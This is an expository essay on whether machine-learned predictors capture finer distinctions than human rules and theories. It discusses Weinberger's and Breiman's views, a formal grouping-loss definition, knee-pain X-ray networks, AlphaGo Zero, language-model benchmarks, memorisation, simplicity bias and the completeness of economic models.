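# Do learned predictive systems capture finer structure than human generalisations?

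## The claim, and what "finer structure" means

In machine learning, people build a predictive program by fitting its behaviour to examples instead of writing that behaviour down as rules. The resulting program is a learned predictor. People now use learned predictors to read handwriting and predict the shapes of proteins, among many other things. An older method is to predict with human generalisations, which are rules, categories, laws and theories that a person can state and apply to many cases by ignoring the differences between them. A doctor uses one when she places a patient in a risk group, and a student uses one when he computes the fall of a coin from its height and the Earth's gravity. Both are examples of coarse-graining, which means describing something in less detail by merging cases or dropping small or fast variables.

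Coarse-graining makes a problem manageable but discards information. Some writers hold that learned predictors succeed because they keep information that human generalisations leave out. Whether this is true of a given system is an empirical question, but we need to define carefully what would count as an answer.

### Weinberger's thesis

David Weinberger, a former philosophy professor who writes about technology, suggested in a 2021 Aeon essay that machine learning may owe its success to a "freedom from the sort of generalisations that we humans can understand". His simplest example is handwriting. A traditional programmer tells the computer that a 1 is an upright line and an 8 is a small circle above a larger one, and the program then misreads many handwritten numerals. A developer who uses machine learning supplies thousands of labelled images without describing the shapes, and the training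 procedure finds statistical relationships among the pixels. Weinberger says that developers of medical systems likewise hold back most of what they know, including the link between smoking and lung disease.

Weinberger acknowledges that trained models generalise, since a program that had only memorised its examples, accidents included, would fail on every new case, a problem called overfitting. He argues that models generalise differently from people. Their generalisations are probabilistic, whereas traditional ones often permit a deduction. People cannot always understand these generalisations and can apply them only by running the model. They can also be very particular. He imagines a pattern of retinal veins that signals arthritis only when fifty other factors in the health record take specific values. In *A Plea for Inexplicability*, Weinberger (2023) added that such generalisations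 may not hold beyond the model that produced them. In *The Rise of Particulars*, Weinberger (2024) restated the thesis in terms of detail, arguing that a trained model often retains more "complex differentiating patterns" than a human mind can grasp.

The later wording is easier to test because we can measure how much useful detail a rule discards, whereas it is hard to see how to measure freedom from generalisation. Weinberger does not try to measure either, and his medical cases are imagined, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

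### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians had a similar argument twenty years earlier. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) divided them into two cultures. Members of the data modelling culture assume a form for the process that produces the data, for example that the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They then estimate the weights and check whether the model fits. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts the outcome, and judge it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2 per cent to the second, and he thought the majority was making a serious mistake.

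Breiman had spent thirteen years as a consultant, and one of his projects illustrates the basic terms. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether an automatic check for chlorine could replace a chemist's slow examination of a compound. A predictor's inputs are called its features. Here they came from the compound's mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into when bombarded. The agency had spectra and known structures for 30,000 compounds. Breiman's team chose 25,000 of them at random as training data, the examples used to fit the predictor. The other 5,000 were held-out data, used only for testing. A flexible enough program can reproduce its training examples perfectly without having learned anything useful, so only the held-out score counts as evidence. The team produced a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, that was right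 95 per cent of the time both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

In another failed project, Breiman tried to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. He had five years of records for training and two for testing, but the false alarm rate was too high. The methods may have been too weak, as Breiman suspected. Or the outcome may have depended on things that nobody recorded, in which case even the best possible predictor would make some error given the recorded inputs. This is called irreducible error. We can't tell from a poor score alone which of the two causes is responsible.

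Breiman concluded from cases like these that simple, interpretable predictors are usually less accurate than complex ones, which he called the Occam dilemma. His main evidence was a comparison between a single decision tree and a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. The forest cut the error rate from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent on a set of letter images, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent on a set of diabetes records.

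Cynthia Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, offers an explanation for that contrast. Very complex neural networks dominate when the features almost completely determine the outcome, as in recognising a chair in a photograph. But very small models usually do about as well when the outcome is noisy and the data come as a table of measurements. She argues that noise leaves many different models with nearly equal accuracy, and that among so many at least a few are likely to be simple. When she worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, using records that went back to the 1880s, no complex method improved on logistic regression, a standard technique that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. She also thinks that Breiman judged simple models too harshly, because the tree-building software of his day did not find the best small trees.

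One of Breiman's own examples lends her some support. It covers 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 features for each. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6 per cent. Logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4 per cent and a random forest 12.3. But when Breiman examined the forest, he found that virtually all its predictive power came from either one of two closely correlated features. Logistic regression on just one of those had an error rate of 15.7 per cent, lower than with all nineteen. A fair part of the forest's advantage therefore came from identifying a single useful variable. The numbers are small (the gap between 17.4 and 12.3 per cent is about eight patients), and Breiman chose the variable with the help of the same patients, which makes the 15.7 look somewhat better than it should. Still, the example shows that a learned predictor can beat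 the experts' model by finding something that people could have stated.

### Whether any learning is free of theory

Mel Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, attacks the broader idea that machine learning can learn from data without theoretical assumptions. Andrews calls this the theory-free ideal and holds that no method of learning from examples could satisfy it. The argument starts from David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises guarantees another. Anyone who infers from observed cases to new ones, as machine learning does, must therefore assume something that the observations do not contain. The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical counterpart to this argument. They show that if every possible environment is equally likely, no learning algorithm generalises better than the rest on average across all of them. When an algorithm does well in our world, it is because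 its inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to choose when several fit the data, suits that world.

People also bring in theory in more ordinary ways, when they frame the problem, collect the data, design the model and judge its output. Andrews's leading example is AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its designers supplied alignments of evolutionarily related sequences and known structures of similar proteins, and they added penalties for impossible bond geometry to the training objective. This is hard to reconcile with Weinberger's remark that developers typically withhold what they know. Breiman's chlorine project also fits Andrews's account, because his team researched the marks that chlorine leaves in a spectrum and used that knowledge to write 1,500 yes–no questions.

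Andrews also gives a cautionary example. Biologists who study gene activity in single cells often compress very high-dimensional data into a two-dimensional plot and identify cell types from the clusters. They recommend the method as free of human preconceptions. In 2021, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape they already knew, and the plot obscured the shape and added groupings that it did not contain.

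Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to include any prior conception of the subject, and on that reading Weinberger's claim that machine learning dispenses with human concepts is false. A narrower claim still holds: a predictor built with human theory can draw distinctions that no human theory contains. AlphaFold's designers built in a great deal of biochemistry, but none of them wrote down the mapping from sequence to shape that the trained system computes.

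### A formal definition

Finer structure means differences between cases that a human generalisation treats as alike, where knowing those differences improves prediction on new cases. The definition requires better prediction because any two patients differ in countless ways, and most of those differences have no bearing on the outcome.

Let X be all the recorded features of a case and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 if the event happens and Y = 0 if it does not. E[Y | X] is the average outcome among cases with features X, which is the probability of the event because Y is either 0 or 1. A human rule g assigns features X to a category g(X), and many different values of X end up in the same category.

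Suppose someone knows only the category. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is then the average outcome in that category, E[Y | g(X)], and the error that remains is the variance of the outcomes inside it. Someone who knows every feature does best with E[Y | X] (*Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) derives the general result), and what remains is the irreducible error. The law of total variance connects the two. It splits the spread of outcomes within a category into the spread among cases with identical features and the spread between the averages of cases with different features:

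Var(Y | g(X)) = E[Var(Y | X) | g(X)] + Var(E[Y | X] | g(X))

Average this over all the categories. The first term on the right becomes the irreducible error, so the improvement available from undoing the merger is

gain = E[ Var( E[Y | X] | g(X) ) ]

This quantity is how much the true probability varies among cases that the rule lumps together. It is zero when all the cases in a category have the same probability, even if they differ in other ways. It is called the grouping loss in the literature on probability forecasts, and *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives it in this form.

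An invented example shows the size of the effect. A rule assigns a 60 per cent risk of some illness to everyone in a group of 1,000 people, and 600 of them do fall ill. Half the group, however, has a risk of 90 per cent and the other half a risk of 30 per cent, and the recorded features are enough to tell the halves apart. The usual measure here is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the stated probability, for which lower is better. When the stated probability p is also the true one, the expected score is p(1 − p). For the rule that is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For a predictor that separates the halves it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in one half and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the other, which averages 0.15. The gain is 0.09. The formula agrees, since each half lies 0.3 from the group's average and 0.3 squared is 0.09. (Some authors sum the error over both outcomes, which doubles all these figures.)

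The rule in this example is perfectly calibrated, meaning that 60 per cent of the people to whom it assigns a 60 per cent risk fall ill, so checking calibration would never reveal the merger. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a cancer-risk score of 0.6 that covers one subgroup in which everybody has cancer and another in which only 20 per cent do. If the subgroups are the same size, separating them would lower the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.08. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards cannot separate the subgroups, because any adjustment based only on the score treats everyone with the same score alike.

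Counting right and wrong answers can also hide finer structure. If the halves had risks of 68 and 52 per cent, a yes–no prediction would be "ill" for everybody, and the accuracy would be 60 per cent, with or without the distinction.

The formula has two limits. First, it describes the best possible predictor, while a real one has to estimate the probabilities from a finite number of examples, and its estimation errors add to its score. In the example, estimates that miss the true risks by 0.3 (as a root mean square) would cancel the entire gain. Second, the irreducible error is irreducible only given the information in the record. A new blood test that split the half at 30 per cent risk into two equal groups, with risks of 60 per cent and zero, would lower the attainable score from 0.15 to 0.105. That improvement would be due to the test, not the learning method.

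In real data nobody knows E[Y | X], so the gain is hard to measure directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by sorting cases with the same score into regions and comparing how often the event happens in each. They applied the method to neural networks for images and text, and found that these networks also give the same score to cases with different probabilities, notably when the data differ from their training data. So both learned predictors and human rules group different cases together, and the machine's grouping is not guaranteed to be finer at every point.

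### Three claims that need separate tests

People who say that a system "sees more than we do" may mean that it predicts better, that it draws finer distinctions, or that it has found the process that generates the data. A few variations on the invented group show that some of these claims can be true when others are false.

| Stated risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 60% for everyone | 0.24 |
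| 90% and 30%, each for the correct half | 0.15 |
| 70% for everyone | 0.25 |
| 90% and 30%, assigned by coin toss | 0.33 |

Suppose the doctors' rule had put the risk at 70 per cent. A system that put it at 60 per cent for everyone would predict better without distinguishing between patients. A system that assigned each patient 90 or 30 per cent by coin toss would draw a distinction the rule lacks, but its predictions would be much worse. So neither a better score nor a more detailed output is enough to establish finer structure. That requires showing that the extra distinctions themselves improve the score on held-out cases.

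Finding the process that generates the data requires still more. Suppose the feature separating the two halves is the patient's hospital ward. The difference in risk is real and will hold for new patients at the same hospital. But moving a patient to the other ward would not change their risk, and the pattern will fail when the hospital reorganises its wards.

Weinberger and Breiman both tend to infer from a model's predictive success that it has captured the underlying process. In his 2023 essay, Weinberger concludes from a model's success "that it works because it's uncovered something truthful about the world", though he allows that an intelligible explanation may sometimes exist but not yet have been found. Breiman held that more accurate models give more reliable information about the mechanism. But when he trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, from different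 random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data. Each gave a different picture of how the inputs relate to the outcome, so they cannot all be right about the process. According to *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled* (2020), the statisticians David Cox and Emanuel Parzen objected at the time that algorithmic methods may be less useful for scientific investigation, however well they predict, because they lack an explicit model of how the data arise.

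It is also possible to know the laws that govern an event and still fail to predict it exactly. Weinberger gives the example of a falling coin, whose exact moment of landing can change because a pigeon has stirred the air.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. The tests below are in the order it makes sense to apply them, because failing an early test can make later results meaningless.

1. Establish what the system learned from. If it had inputs that the human rule lacked, or if its designers built the relevant knowledge in, a better score does not show that learning found the difference.
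2. Measure on held-out data how much the human rule leaves unexplained. One useful figure is the rule's completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that it already delivers.
3. Look for shortcuts, patterns that predict well in the data at hand but have no connection with the outcome of the kind the user assumes, and for artefacts of the way people gathered or processed the data.
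4. Train a system in a world whose rules the experimenter already knows, such as planets moving under Newton's law of gravitation, and see whether it recovers the law or only the trajectories.
5. Try the system on cases unlike those in its training record, where a mere summary of past patterns should break down.
6. Extract what the predictor relies on and teach it to people. If they improve, the structure was finer than their old rules and yet within human reach, which is where Weinberger's thesis and Rudin's reply most directly disagree.

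All six depend on someone being able to check the answers against observed outcomes or a known law. If nobody can check a system's answers, we need indirect evidence and some way to make its reports match what it has detected.

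## Establishing what the system learned from

Most training examples include a right answer, and these answers limit what a predictor can learn. If the answers come from a human rule, a system that matches them perfectly has learned that rule and nothing finer, however detailed its inputs are.

In the notation of the previous section, let L be the answer attached to a case. A system that minimises squared error against L approaches E[L | X], the average answer for cases with features X, whereas the best prediction of the outcome is E[Y | X]. If the people who supplied the answers applied the rule g without mistakes, L and E[L | X] both equal g(X). If they made random errors that cancel out, E[L | X] still equals g(X). The trained system would then follow their rule more consistently than they did and might well score better, but it would still merge exactly the same cases. It can learn a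 finer distinction only if the answers vary with details that the rule ignores. This can happen because experts notice more than they can state, or because the answers do not come from experts.

Most training answers come from labels people assign, text people write, outcomes somebody measures, or games a program plays against itself.

### Labels and measured outcomes

Knee osteoarthritis shows how much the choice between a label and an outcome can matter. Radiologists grade its severity from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale of 0 to 4, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Many people with a low grade have knee pain, and some with visible damage have none. Black patients in the United States also report far more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Earlier research had therefore suggested that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee,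 such as stress.

In 2021, researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley tested the alternative, that the cause is in the knee but the grade doesn't capture it. They had 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. They trained a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower numbers mean more pain. They tested the network on 1,295 patients who were not in the training data.

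Among the held-out patients, Black patients scored on average 10.6 points worse than the rest. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9 per cent of it. Adjusting instead for the network's prediction reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for these two shares are wide (3 to 16 per cent and 33 to 56 per cent) but do not overlap.

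This fits the definition of finer structure. Knees that radiologists had graded alike differed in how much they hurt, and the X-rays contained signs of the difference. When the researchers predicted pain from the grade and the network's output together, the output still improved the prediction, but the grade no longer added anything significant. They also divided the network's output into five bands of the same sizes as the five grades, and the bands still explained more of the variation in pain than the grades did. So the network had sorted the knees differently rather than just subdividing the old scale. It still left most of the variation in pain unexplained, accounting for 16 per cent compared with 10 per cent for the grade. The researchers could not say which features of the knee the network was using, and they had not yet tested it on an independent population.

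Even this network learned partly from human labels. Its designers also trained it to reproduce the radiologists' grade and 18 other features radiologists score, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. But pain was the primary target, and they chose the network's settings by how well it predicted pain.

The mix of patients mattered too. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on sets of the same size that included Black patients reduced it 4.9 times as much on average.

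People still decide which outcome to record, and a poor choice can bring a human bias back in. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that selected high-risk patients for extra care, using health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, but the problem can arise wherever a measurement reflects how institutions treat people. Physical measurements can also incorporate theory. For instance, the records used to train weather predictors are partly the output of a physics model.

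### Self-play

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human examples. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program searches through 1,600 simulated continuations, using the network's outputs as a guide. The search usually finds stronger moves than the network alone would choose. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network guides the next round of games. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games in about three days.

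For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on games between human amateurs. They then tested both kinds of network on professional games that neither had been trained on.

| Network | Professional moves predicted correctly | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

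The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Anyone who judged the two by their agreement with experts would have picked the weaker player. The last column is harder to interpret, because Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won, yet their table gives it the higher error.

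The program learned by playing against itself, without human examples, but its designers still gave it some human knowledge. They supplied the rules, a scoring method, a network whose layout matches the grid of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. The program rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favoured previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners meet early.

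It is also unclear how much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from finer distinctions. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the 40-day version reached 5,185. Without search, its network reached only 3,055, a little below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Much of its strength therefore came from calculation during play. Finding out whether the network has concepts that strong players lack requires looking inside it, as researchers later did for chess with its successor, AlphaZero.

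This approach also needs a domain where a computer can generate and score unlimited cases exactly. The rules of Go make that possible, but nobody has equivalent rules for knee pain.

### Text

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. The text is full of human categories, but it also contains individual measurements, case reports and experimental results that nobody has yet generalised from. The model might learn from either.

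In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models keep the distinctions people make within a category, such as rating a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. They digitised such ratings from three psychology studies of the 1970s, with 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the embeddings of more than 40 models. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside a model. When the researchers clustered the items by their embeddings, the results matched the human categories fairly well. Agreement averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

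The models matched human judgments of typicality much less well. The researchers measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, and checked whether the closest items were the ones people found most typical. The correlation was below 0.15 for most models of the type behind current chatbots, and 0.38 for BERT, an older and much smaller model.

Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress more aggressively than people and lose nuance, which is nearly the opposite of Weinberger's thesis. One of their arguments is weaker than it looks. They score a set of categories by the formula

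score = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from their category's centre)

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category C reveals about which item X it is, β sets the balance between the two terms, and a lower score counts as more efficient. The models' clusters beat the human categories. But the distances are distances between embeddings, and the clustering method works by making those same distances small. Nobody fitted the human categories to the embeddings, so they were always likely to lose.

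The typicality result does not depend on this formula, but it concerns a distinction that people already make. A model could lack that distinction and still make others that people do not. The study also examined the models' embeddings rather than their answers, and it had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

Luo, Rechardt and their co-workers tested prediction directly. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), they introduced BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, each in two versions. One is the original. In the other, a neuroscientist has changed the result, for example from an increase to a decrease, and left the background and methods alone. The task is to pick the original. For the language models, the researchers calculated each version's perplexity,

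PPL = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where t is the number of word fragments and p is the probability the model gives to each fragment after reading the ones before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Fifteen models averaged 81.4 per cent, and 171 human experts averaged 63.4. Guessing would give 50. Counting only the answers of people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item raised the human figure to 66.2.

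The models had probably not just memorised the papers. Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience articles that excluded the test items, and it too beat the experts. Accuracy fell sharply when they showed the models only the sentences containing the result, so the models must also have been using the background and methods. People and models mostly found different items hard, with a correlation in difficulty of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

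So the models use different cues than neuroscientists do, but those cues may not be facts about the brain. Only one version of each abstract contained an editor's changes, so a model could be responding partly to traces of the editing. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. The skill evidently does not require anything like human reading. This result fits either a model that has learned a great deal of neuroscience or one that has learned what abstracts usually look like.

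Language models have less of a lead over people in newer studies, which use different tasks. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that frontier models correctly predicted the outcomes of 14 to 26 per cent of experiments in the natural sciences, while experts managed about 20 per cent. The experts were much better at judging when their predictions were reliable. They were right 80 per cent of the time on the questions they considered most feasible and 5 per cent of the time on those they considered infeasible, but the models could not do this. On BrainBench, the models' confidence did track their accuracy, perhaps because Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the models' probabilities, which they suspect are more reliable than answers to a prompt. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people forecast advances in AI research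 better than GPT-4o did from the same evidence, but GPT-4o was an old model by then.

A language model certainly learns from more text than a person could read. It is less clear whether the model also draws distinctions that no writer has drawn, partly because it could outperform individual experts without them.

### Averaging out human errors

A system can outperform everyone it learned from without detecting anything they missed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, demonstrated this with chess. They trained each network solely to predict the next character in transcripts of online games, using only games by players below a certain rating. They gave the networks neither a view of the board nor the rules.

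Suppose that k players choose their moves with probabilities f₁, …, fₖ. A network that imitates the whole group perfectly learns the average,

f̄ = (f₁ + … + fₖ) / k

If the network draws its moves at random from this average, its expected result is the average of the players' results, which cannot be better than the best player's. The proof assumes that all the players face the same positions. But the network also has a setting called the temperature, which controls how random its choices are. At a low temperature, it plays its most probable move almost every time.

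Ten players in the same position might each find the right move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise make a mistake that none of the others makes. Averaged over the players, the right move has a probability of 40 per cent and each of the ten mistakes has a probability of 6 per cent. A network that samples from this average plays the right move 40 per cent of the time, while one that always chooses the most probable move plays it every time. Choosing the most probable move works like taking a vote among the players, in which each mistake gets less support than the right move.

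At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training games, since a vote helps only when the voters make different mistakes. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, probably those where weak players are liable to blunder.

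Averaging can also combine specialists. If one player understands endgames and another understands openings, and both play at random elsewhere, the vote follows whichever player knows what to do. The resulting system draws more distinctions than either player, but each of those distinctions was already made by at least one of them.

When the training data came from experts, a score above every individual expert's is therefore weak evidence of finer structure. A vote among the experts would be a fairer comparison. The human figure of 63.4 per cent on BrainBench is an average of individual scores, and a vote among the neuroscientists might have done better. Averaging of expert judgements is less likely to explain the result of the knee study, because the main training target was what patients felt rather than what radiologists thought.

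### Rare cases and simple features

Learned predictors can also store rare cases that a general rule would drop. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman defines a system as having memorised an example if it gives the right answer with that example in its training data and probably would not without it. He argues that systems often have to memorise to predict well, although this sounds like the overfitting that Weinberger describes. Many real datasets have a long tail, meaning that they contain a few common kinds of case and many rare ones, and a rare kind may appear in the training data only once.

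Suppose there are 1,000 rare subgroups, each making up one in 10,000 cases, so that together they account for a tenth of all cases. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 368 of these subgroups will appear exactly once, and those subgroups will supply about 3.7 per cent of future cases. A system that memorises the single examples has a chance of getting those future cases right, while one that discards them as flukes will have learned nothing specific to those subgroups.

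Some one-offs, however, are flukes. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, a mislabelled example and the only member of a rare subgroup are statistically indistinguishable during training. The system has to memorise both or neither. Memorising both is better when errors are few and a wrong label misleads the system only about similar cases. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), Feldman and Zhang confirmed the theory on image classification, and others later confirmed it on language tasks. The survey adds that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical result extends to typical datasets.

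Memorised cases count as finer structure if they improve predictions for new members of the same subgroup. They may also help with new combinations of rare features. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a system can combine what it has memorised about each feature separately. People keep lists of exceptions too, but not hundreds of thousands of them. Storing exceptions on that scale is probably the most straightforward way a learned predictor can hold more detail than a human rule.

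However, neural networks are biased towards learning simple features. Shah and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), built datasets in which several features each predicted the answer, and one was simpler than the rest. In one dataset, a single cut-off on the simple feature separated the two classes, while each of the other features needed a boundary with several pieces. The networks did no better than chance when only the simple feature was scrambled. They still separated the classes perfectly when all the complex features were scrambled instead, so they had ignored those features completely. Increasing the number of complex features made no difference.

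The simple feature already gave these networks every answer, so training did little to make them learn anything finer. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the early demonstrations used partly artificial data of this kind. In most real problems, simple features leave some errors, which further training can reduce as the network learns complex features or memorises exceptions. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so whether they learn the finer detail depends on the data and on how long they are trained.

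*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can also harm some groups more than others, even when the training data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because those groups' cases are more complex for the model. One system may therefore draw fine distinctions among some patients and only crude ones among others. An average score over all patients would hide this, so it is worth testing each group separately.

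## Measuring how much the human rule leaves unexplained

A learned predictor can find finer structure only if the human rule has left some to find. The rule's error rate does not settle this, because a rule can predict badly either when it ignores something useful or when the outcome is mostly chance. In *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) separate the two possibilities with a measure they call completeness:

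completeness = (naive error − rule's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

The naive error is the error of an uninformed guess, and the best achievable error is the irreducible error given the recorded features. A rule is 0 per cent complete if it does no better than the guess, and 100 per cent complete if it could not be improved without new information.

In the invented group with true risks of 90 and 30 per cent, guessing 50 per cent for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.25, the rule's 60 per cent gives 0.24, and the best possible predictor gives 0.15. The rule achieves 0.01 of the possible 0.10 improvement, so it is 10 per cent complete. The missing 90 per cent is the grouping loss of 0.09 divided by 0.10.

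Two rules can have the same error but very different completeness. Fudenberg and colleagues imagine an outcome that depends on two yes–no features, and a rule that predicts 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how many of them are present. If the features matter equally, the rule's expected error is 0.125 and no predictor can do better. If one feature matters nine times as much as the other, the rule's error is still 0.125, but a predictor that weights the features separately can reduce it to 0.045.

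The result also depends on the naive guess. If we had guessed the group's true average of 60 per cent, the rule would have matched the guess and its completeness would have been zero. A rule can also score poorly only because its numbers are wrong, like the doctors' rule that put everyone's risk at 70 per cent. Fudenberg and colleagues largely avoid this problem by fitting each theory's adjustable numbers to training data before testing it.

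### Estimating the best achievable error

With real data, researchers have to estimate the best achievable error. This is easy when each combination of features occurs many times. They make a lookup table with a row for each combination, enter the average outcome of the training examples in that row, and test the table on held-out examples. They don't have to assume anything about how the features relate to the outcome, so with enough examples per row, the table's error approaches the best achievable error.

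Laboratory experiments often meet this condition, because the experimenter can put the same question to a hundred people. In hospitals, where two patients rarely have identical records, researchers can instead use the error of a flexible learned predictor as a stand-in for the lowest achievable error. Apart from luck in the test sample, the predictor's error can't be lower than that. The stand-in therefore makes the achievable improvement look too small and the rule look too complete, so the figure is an upper bound on completeness. If a flexible model had an error of 0.20 on the invented group, the rule would appear 20 per cent complete instead of 10, and if the model only matched the rule's 0.24, the rule would appear 100 per cent complete.

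If a flexible model clearly beats a well-fitted rule using the same features, the rule has missed something, but if the model fails to beat it, the rule may be complete or the model may be poor.

### Lotteries, games and invented coin flips

Fudenberg and colleagues had enough repeated cases to use lookup tables for three kinds of human behaviour. Below, errors for lotteries and coin flips are mean squared errors, and errors for games are the share of wrong predictions.

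| Behaviour and theory | Naive error | Theory's error | Best achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries: cumulative prospect theory | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games with no plainly inferior action: cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games where cooperation would pay much more: cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games with one clearly best action against a random opponent: cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
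| Imitating coin flips: Rabin (2002) | 0.25 | 0.2494 | 0.2441 | 10% |
| Imitating coin flips: Rabin and Vayanos (2010) | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

For the lotteries, 179 students in Zurich stated the sure payment they would find as good as each of 50 gambles with two possible prizes. The naive guess was the gamble's average payout. Cumulative prospect theory adjusts this in two ways. It treats gains and losses differently, and it replaces each probability p with a decision weight

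w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where δ and γ are numbers fitted to the data. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, for instance, a 5 per cent chance of a prize counts as if it were about 19 per cent. The theory's error looks large, but most of what remains is disagreement among the students, which no predictor can anticipate if it knows only the gamble.

A theory flexible enough to fit almost anything will be nearly complete, so prospect theory's high score does not prove that it is right. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure of restrictiveness. Researchers generate random patterns of behaviour, find the theory's best fit to each, and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline. A score of 0 means the theory can fit any pattern, and 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the baseline does. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify,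 and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reports that prospect theory scores only 0.28 on two-prize gambles. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead adjusts completeness itself, lowering a theory's score when many of its possible settings fit badly. These refinements matter for deciding whether prospect theory describes how people think, but for these gambles a learned predictor with the same inputs can still barely improve on the theory's predictions.

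In the games, each player picks one of three actions without knowing the other's choice. The cognitive hierarchy theory supposes that some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and others reply to a mixture of those. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier draft of the same research, points out that in these games the theory always predicted the action with the highest average payoff. That one-sentence rule was 97 per cent complete in games where one action had a much higher average payoff than the others. In the other two sets of games, it missed about a third of the achievable improvement. However, the lookup table was built from other people's play in the same games. It shows that play in each game follows a pattern, but a predictor given a new game has to work out the pattern from the payoffs.

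The theories did worst on imitated coin flips. People tried to write sequences of eight flips that would pass for random, and the task was to predict the eighth from the first seven. Both theories assume that people switch too often, putting heads after tails and tails after heads. The lookup table improved on the naive guess by 0.0059, about seven times as much as the better theory. (The 10 and 14 per cent are rough figures, because the standard errors of the theories' scores are about as large as their gains.)

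But much of the structure the theories missed was fairly coarse. Fudenberg and colleagues also tried an eight-row table that recorded only how many of the first seven flips were heads, and it gave 59 per cent of the achievable improvement. A theory's incompleteness therefore shows that there is more to find, but anyone crediting a learned predictor with distinctions beyond human reach should first check whether a better simple rule would predict as well.

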